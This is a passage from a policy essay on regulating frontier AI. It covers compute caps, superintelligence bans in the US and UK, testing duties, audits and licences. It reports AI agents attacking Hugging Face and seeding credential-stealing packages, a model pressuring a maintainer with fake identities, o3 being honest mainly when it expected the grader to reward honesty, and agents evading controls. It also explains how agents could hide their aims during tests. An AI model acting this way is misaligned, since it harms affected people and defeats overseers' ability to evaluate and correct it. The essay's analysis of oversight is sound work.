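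None of these measures involves counting FLOP. The owner of a chip that reports its location can still use it to train any model. The closest thing to a cap now in force is a licensing requirement that relies on paperwork. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of processing power, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

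Chips that need permission to compute are still at the prototype stage. Aguirre cites a proof-of-concept project and a 2024 design by James Petrie, in which the chip's built-in software checks a licence without an internet connection. The custodian would issue a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, and the chip would count down and stop at zero. An H100 with a licence for 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would run out after about 28 hours, so the custodian could shut down a model within roughly a day by not issuing a new licence.

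A cruder method may be easier to build. Developers need very fast links between chips to train a large model, so a chipmaker could limit the size of any cluster by giving each chip a fixed list of the others it may connect to.

Aguirre says current chips have the hardware for a first version, and software updates could add many of the functions. But he accepts that a lasting system needs new chips. Until the new chips replaced the old ones, anyone with enough unmodified chips could ignore the custodian. MIRI considers large secret clusters a particular danger.

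### Privacy, security and state power

Aguirre answers the privacy objection by limiting what the chips report. The custodian would learn how much the chips had computed but would not see the data or the model, and anyone could inspect the reporting software. This is a fairly good answer. The totals would still reveal when a company was training a large model, but the system is meant to reveal that.

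The security objection is more serious. Permission chips give the custodian an off switch for much of the world's AI, and a hostile government or a criminal who stole the custodian's keys could use it too. Aguirre suggests dividing the power, so that a chip might need signatures from any three of five custodians. An attacker would have to steal three keys to authorise a forbidden run, but could also halt a legal run by knocking three custodians offline. AI models are getting very good at breaking into networks.

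The chips must also withstand tampering by their owners. Aguirre points out that security hardware in phones has generally worked well. But a government that wanted to cheat could spend several years taking thousands of chips apart in a laboratory, whereas a phone thief has only one phone and little time.

Aguirre concedes that his plan looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation", because governments would have so much say over how people use computing power. He replies that it is far safer than merging the AI companies with the state, as some people propose. That may be true, but it won't reassure a country whose hospitals run on chips that Washington can switch off. Other governments would share control only at the plan's international stage, so until then they would have a strong reason to buy unrestricted chips if anyone sold them.

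### Lowering the cap, or using it as a filter

The simplest reply to the erosion problem is for a regulator to lower the cap as methods improve, which Aguirre's plan allows. MIRI would start much lower, with a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and compulsory approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it would let people keep using existing models. MIRI's team doesn't think today's leading models are dangerous in the relevant sense. They argue for stopping early because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and they compare this to a driver who should brake on knowing that there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog.

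Lower caps are harder to enforce. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and admits that a regulator probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small. Caps also have a floor of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which MIRI chose as its monitoring threshold because ordinary users and hobbyists won't cross it by accident. A regulator who started with a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> and lowered it in step with efficiency gains would reach that floor after 8.4 years if efficiency tripled each year, or after four years if it grew tenfold each year (see the last column of the erosion table).

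MIRI would slow the cap's erosion by also restricting research on better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than limiting chips. The cap might slow its own erosion without that restriction if new methods depend on ever larger training runs. Aguirre defends the cap mainly as a way to gain time. He expects it to become harder to maintain over the next decade and says that rules based on risk or ability may have to replace it. On the present evidence, a cap that regulators kept lowering might gain several years, which could be very valuable if researchers and governments used them well.

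Other defenders want a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Mistakes then matter less. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer must run some unnecessary tests, whereas a cap would stop her from building it. The European law already works partly this way, because the Commission can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold and must update the figure when necessary. California's legislators also saw limits to compute as a measure of risk. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, includes their finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks.

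The computing threshold can still fail as a filter, because dangerous models below it may go unnoticed. The Commission can act against such a model only once it learns what the model can do, and the developer doesn't have to run the risk tests that would show this.

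## Legal bans and slowdowns

A ban forbids a particular kind of system, whereas a compute cap applies regardless of what a developer is building. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed making it a crime to develop superintelligence. Amodei opposes a ban but has called for laws that would slow development.

### What a ban must specify

A ban has to define the forbidden system clearly enough for developers to know in advance whether they are building one. It also has to specify which stage it covers, such as research, training, use inside the company or public release. A court, a minister or an agency must decide whether a particular system falls under the ban. The penalty has to be severe enough that a company can't treat it as a cost of doing business.

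The stage at which a ban applies is especially important for AI. The European Union's AI Act already forbids selling or using some systems, such as those that score people on their social behaviour, but a company may still build them. This is reasonable for social scoring, which harms nobody until someone uses it, but a ban at the point of sale would not prevent a system from causing harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

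### Outcomes, capabilities and agency

Some campaigners would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that this definition can't work, because the only conclusive proof that a system met it would be extinction, which "leaves no survivors to enforce it". A court could try to act earlier by asking whether a system was likely to cause extinction, but it would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability.

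The lawyer would instead ban the capabilities that make a catastrophe possible, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. Similarly, nuclear inspectors watch for 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and don't have to prove that anyone would have started a war with it. But deception is harder to measure than plutonium, because two competent laboratories could test the same model and reach different answers. A developer may also learn that a model has a forbidden capability only after training it, when the illegal system already exists.

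A ban could also depend on agency, meaning how far a system pursues long-term goals without human direction. Such a ban would allow a system that was superhuman at proving theorems but only answered questions. Aguirre's definition of AGI combines agency with capability, since the systems he most wants to prevent are all three of highly autonomous, general and intelligent. But because a chatbot and an agent can share weights, a ban on agents would have to control everyone who holds a capable model's weights. It would also affect agents that AI companies already sell.

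### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders' announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

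The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to send the department their plans before development and get its approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means the state dissolves them.

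The phrase "match or exceed" is a serious problem, because the summary doesn't specify which humans it means:

| Meaning of "human" | Performance of systems already on sale | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions right, against about 91% for one person, and Claude Fable 5.2 gets 74.2% on an expert-level exam | Almost certainly |
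| A competent professional | The best models finish about half of week-long technical tasks, but none of six met Epoch AI's standard for employees | Arguably |
| The best experts in nearly every field | AI has beaten all specialists on some mathematical problems but is much weaker at judging research | No |

A court would probably start by reading "human" as the typical adult, the word's most natural meaning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would then be illegal, and the department would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors presumably do not want this, since Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

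Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the definition as covering systems that "exceed" human cognitive ability. Dropping "match" from the definition would make little difference, because present systems already exceed the typical adult at many tasks. Naming the standard of comparison would help far more, for example by banning systems that outperform leading experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

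The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports would include the ability to deceive humans. Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, so the ban would cover it, and probably every other leading model too.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wants "a more measured approach". The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in early January.

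### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September, using a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition does not compare machines with people.

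This definition differs from the usual meaning of the word. A system that surpassed every scientist would be legal if it couldn't threaten the state, while one that could only hack might be illegal. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, is a borderline case. A similar attack on a police or military network could do serious damage, but nobody was defending the simulated one.

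Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a stricter test in an amendment to a different bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Read literally, this definition covers only systems that can do all three.

Developers would be more exposed to the bill's rules on precursors. The draft names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Anyone who deliberately works to make a system materially better at one of them would be guilty of facilitating superintelligence, which would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

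A developer who improves such a skill by accident could also be guilty if she was reckless. The court would presume there had been a substantial risk, then ask whether a reasonable person with her knowledge would have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra was far better at hacking than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had trained Astra in Britain under this law, its engineers would probably have had to defend themselves against that presumption. The definition of superintelligence might not cover present systems, but the precursor rules could apply to the next ordinary upgrade.

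The draft is most precise about automated AI research, which it bans with the same maximum penalties. The offence covers AI systems with "material autonomy", meaning that they set or influence the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person approving these before each important stage. This is a workable rule against recursive self-improvement, but an engineer could satisfy its wording by approving plans she didn't understand.

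| | US bill | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned stages | Development and deployment | Development, deployment and operation |
| Other restraints | Pause on advanced AI until rules exist | Limits on precursor skills, ban on automated AI research, reports from major compute suppliers |
| Who decides | A new federal department | Courts, with wide powers for the Home Secretary |
| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
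| Penalty for companies | Dissolution | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |

The UK draft would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. It would bind Google DeepMind's staff in London but not an American company that trained a model in Texas.

The government agrees with Sobel about some of the dangers. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister told Parliament that agents had taken consequential actions their operators hadn't intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). But the government won't support the ban. When more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was exploring narrower measures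 on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The UK's general policy, set out in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. That suits an AI tool in a hospital, but it wouldn't stop a developer from building a dangerous system and using it internally.

Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. That debate probably didn't happen, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

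On 30 November, Burnham offered MPs four principles instead of a ban: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

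### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

Both bills followed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. An earlier bill to halt new AI data centres, drafted in March for the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes this demand.

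The Statement therefore proposes a ban with conditions for lifting it, but doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor ControlAI's draft includes such conditions, although a later legislature could repeal either ban.

Polls suggest that many people would support a ban like this. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the institute, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. In Britain, 60% of respondents to a YouGov poll for ControlAI earlier that year would outlaw AI smarter than humans. Neither poll covered life sentences for programmers. Campaigners paid for both polls, and the American figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban.

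### Agents that no test can clear

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) made a case in the journal *Science* for a ban based on agency. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, they propose forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are systems designed to choose plans according to how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. The argument goes roughly as follows:

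1. If people can withhold an agent's reward, the agent can secure more reward in the long run by taking that power away from them. A capable enough planner could work this out.
2. An attempt to take control too early would fail, and people would correct the agent. It therefore has a reason to behave well until it has a real chance of success.
3. If a test offers no such chance, good behaviour during the test reveals little. If it does offer one, the test itself is dangerous.
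4. No safe test can therefore show that the agent is safe, so developers should not build it.

Suppose a developer thinks her agent has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A safe agent would always pass her test, and a dangerous one would recognise it as a test and pass 99% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 49.7%. Passing 500 tests would lower it to 0.7% if a dangerous agent had an independent 1% chance of failing each one. But if an agent that recognises one test recognises them all, the extra tests provide almost no further evidence.

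So the argument relies on agents being very good at recognising tests and hiding their aims. Højmark and colleagues' results partly support this, since the late snapshot of o3 they studied was honest mainly when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident expected someone to inspect their methods and still left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to find. Current agents are poor at concealment, though more capable ones may be better at it.

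Besides watching how an agent behaves, researchers can also change its beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or look inside the network for signs of deception. If one of these methods became reliable, an agent could no longer pass just by behaving well. Højmark and colleagues' method isn't reliable enough yet.

It is also hard to define what the ban covers. Developers mostly train today's agents to finish tasks that take people hours or days, so these agents may not count as long-term planners. But if the length of the tasks they can complete keeps doubling every few months, there is no obvious point at which a long task becomes a long-term plan. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources needed to produce them, which leads back to limits on compute.

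Tests can't prove an agent safe, but that alone doesn't justify a ban. A company can't prove that its new treasurer won't steal in ten years, so it limits her access and audits the accounts. Those precautions work because one treasurer can do only limited damage. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest for agents that could defeat any such precautions, and much weaker for the agents companies sell today.

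### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would sacrifice great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Pacing, unlike a halt, lets companies continue to train models but slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

In his September essay, Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He also forecasts that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could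 be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He notes that some agreements between companies would need government support. One likely reason is that competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

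By November he was proposing legislation, in what he called an early outline based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

Assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly give regulators information, while the speed limits and pacing would restrain development directly. A ban on releasing models would not be an adequate substitute for these restraints, because recursive self-improvement happens inside the company and could continue without a release.

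### How a speed limit could work

A regulator could limit how much research AI systems do. In Forethought's accelerating example, the first four doublings of efficiency take about five and a half months because the number of AI researchers doubles each time. If the law allowed only one AI researcher, the same doublings would take about 16 months, and each would take longer than the last.

A fixed limit on the number of chips wouldn't hold the amount of AI research constant as efficiency improves. After four doublings of efficiency, each chip could do 16 times as much research, so a regulator would have to cut the number of chips allowed for AI research to a sixteenth just to keep the total the same. The regulator would also need a reliable measure of efficiency, and the published estimates disagree widely.

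Requiring human approval at every stage, as ControlAI's draft does, would be simpler. If people had to understand each plan before approving it, the work could move only as fast as they could follow it. An embedded evaluator could check whether engineers were reading the plans or just signing them.

The law could also limit how quickly a company's models improve. Top scores on Epoch AI's capability index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a regulator could try to halve that pace by forbidding a company from raising its best score by more than seven points a year. But a company could evade the limit by training a model to underperform on benchmarks, and the index is a poor measure of how well models do work that needs expert judgement.

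### Whether a slowdown favours the leaders

Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, so a rule that slowed everyone could protect its position. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would probably change if they got in its way. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that this concern hasn't stopped Amodei from taking the company public. He also thinks evaluators will be ineffective without government enforcement, because many will hope for much better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

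The objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but a weaker reason to reject a speed limit, which could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and a strict limit would take away much of that advantage. Who gains would depend on the law's design, because the leader would stay ahead if every company could improve by the same amount each year, but the others could catch up if the law restrained only the most capable models.

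Karpf wrote before Amodei's November essay, which relies more on legislation. He would still have reason to object if the companies shaped that legislation.

### The case against bans

**Lost benefits.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If superhuman AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, each year of delay would lead to six million preventable deaths. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A 50-year ban would have to reduce it by almost four points. By this calculation, a short delay is much easier to justify than a permanent ban, though the calculation leaves out future generations and all harms other than death. Supporters of a ban reply that narrower AI tools could provide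 most of the cures.

An American pause could let foreign rivals catch up. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If an American company were nine months ahead of a Chinese rival and the rival kept its pace, a complete pause would erase the lead in nine months, and progress at half speed would erase it in 18. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls to slow other countries, but they would start the American pause before reaching an agreement. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to this.

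In *The AI Ban We Need*, ControlAI's leader, Miotti (2025), cites the recovery of the ozone layer as evidence that countries can act together against a serious threat. The precedent is encouraging, but protecting the ozone layer was easier than restraining AI would be, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged it and a country that secretly kept using them gained no military advantage.

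**State power.** Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called an earlier licensing bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason (2025). His objection applies even more strongly to a ban. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary order a company to stop an activity for six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no law. She would have to state her grounds, consider milder measures and explain any renewal to Parliament.

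The draft's best safeguard is that its bans also bind the Crown, so the government couldn't legally build its own superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary describes a ban on any "person or entity" building one but doesn't mention the armed forces. A ban that exempted the armed forces could leave the government as the only legal owner of the most powerful AI.

American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A ban on AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" could be challenged on that ground. Supporters can reply that juries already decide what is "reckless" or "reasonable", and that developers should stay well below the prohibited level of capability. But juries know roughly how a reasonable driver behaves, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

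ControlAI's draft would partly address this by requiring the Home Secretary to publish the precautions that developers must take. It would also reduce liability for people who report their own mistakes. However, the regulations may include thresholds for a "material" improvement only as evidence, not conclusive proof, so a developer could stay below every published threshold and still be prosecuted. If the thresholds were binding, developers would know whether they were within the law, but less careful companies would also know exactly how far they could go.

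## Testing duties, licences and liability for developers

Governments can also let companies build powerful AI and make them answer for how they do it. California and the European Union already require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report accidents, and members of Congress have written three bills that go further. Four tools are available:

| Tool | Developer's duty | Who checks | After a breach |
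|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Publish a plan, follow it and report serious accidents | A regulator, mostly from the developer's own documents | Fines |
| Outside audits | Let independent experts test models and safeguards | The auditors, who report to a regulator or the public | Fines, or only bad publicity if the audit is voluntary |
| Licences | Get permission before releasing or using a model | A regulator, or testers it has approved | The company can't release the model |
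| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause | A court, once somebody sues | Damages |

A licence restrains a company more than an audit does, and an audit restrains it more than a plan does. Liability is harder to rank because it applies only after harm has occurred, and its strength depends on what victims must prove and how much the company can pay.

### Safety plans and incident reports

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed.

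California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. According to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*, developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report to the state on catastrophic risks every quarter. They have 15 days to disclose a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Because each developer writes its own framework, the state can punish a company for breaking its commitments but has little power to punish it for making weak ones.

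The penalties also differ in size. California can demand up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The European maximum is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

Regulators can only respond to incidents they hear about, so it matters which ones developers must report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU AI Act may not have required it to, as the legal research institute LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical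 objects.

Legislators wrote that definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice has similar wording, but neither document binds a court.

The Act applies to models on the EU market, so an attack that involved only internal models might escape the duty to report. This attack mostly involved an unreleased model, but it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act.

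OpenAI's record suggests that these gaps matter. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report the incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation, which is charitable but plausible.

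California's definition is even narrower. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it causes death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a leading model without the developer having to tell California. The other reportable incidents are catastrophes that kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can hardly judge that risk with confidence. The duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and public data don't show whether OpenAI's research model used that much.

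California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or attacking a computer system on its own, even if nobody is hurt. It also wants them to report near misses, and wants the state to have the power to investigate. This would be a clear improvement, because near misses can warn a regulator before any harm is done. It might also produce many trivial reports, since agents get around minor restrictions fairly often, so the state would need some way to sort them.

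### Outside audits

A regulator who reads a safety plan learns only what the company chose to write. An auditor can run the model, try to defeat its safeguards and find out whether staff follow the plan.

The US government has so far asked for audits without requiring them by law. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is looser than it sounds, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

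1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

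The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

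It matters a great deal who chooses and pays those auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

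AI audits could easily go wrong in the same way. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would stop a company from paying for a particular answer, but not from hiring a friendlier auditor the following year.

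Supporters of private auditing see competition as its main advantage. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, quoted in Capitol Releases, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, would cope better. This could work if a regulator assigned the verifiers and punished them for missing dangers. If developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an industry of private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent.

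Britain has government testers at the AI Security Institute, but they have no statutory backing. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers some powers to regulate AI safety, mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers by October.

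### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model for a few days. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's, as it explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

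OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. But OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Evaluators with access to a developer's unpublished material can reach conclusions that outsiders could not reach from a published safety plan. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, it saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version. These led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

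The public still has to take much of this on trust, because a company can redact the most important evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's report on its research speed. Some redactions are reasonable, because a full account of a company's weaknesses would help attackers. A regulator with legal access to the unredacted evidence could judge whether the company was protecting trade secrets or only avoiding embarrassment.

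These arrangements also exist only because two companies agreed to them. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They want mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to require independent monitors in every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

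### Licences, official and unofficial

A licence requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, whereas an audit rule normally lets it release the model unless somebody finds a serious problem. OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced AI off the market until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

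The United States now has something close to a licensing system for AI models, although no law requires a licence. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

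The Anthropic case is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, and the government needed no new law to do it. But the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies can't easily plan for a rule they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company or whether that standard has much to do with safety. A published licensing law could be just as strict, but it would at least give companies a rule to appeal against.

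### Three bills in Congress

Democrats in Congress have proposed three main bills on frontier AI, one of them with a Republican co-sponsor. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Lori Trahan |
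| Stage | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft | New version of a July bill |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main restraint | No release without approval | Models must meet government safety standards | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's informal approach into law. SAFE is probably the strongest of the three because evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models improve.

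SAFE's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The regulator would need time to hire staff and write standards, but probably not 18 months for every standard.

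Emergency powers may therefore matter most at first, and their strength depends on the conditions for using them. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. A final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

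Anthropic's draft would set a higher threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded OpenAI's controls, but they caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so officials would have had to argue that a much worse attack was about to follow.

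Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. That seems right, given what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

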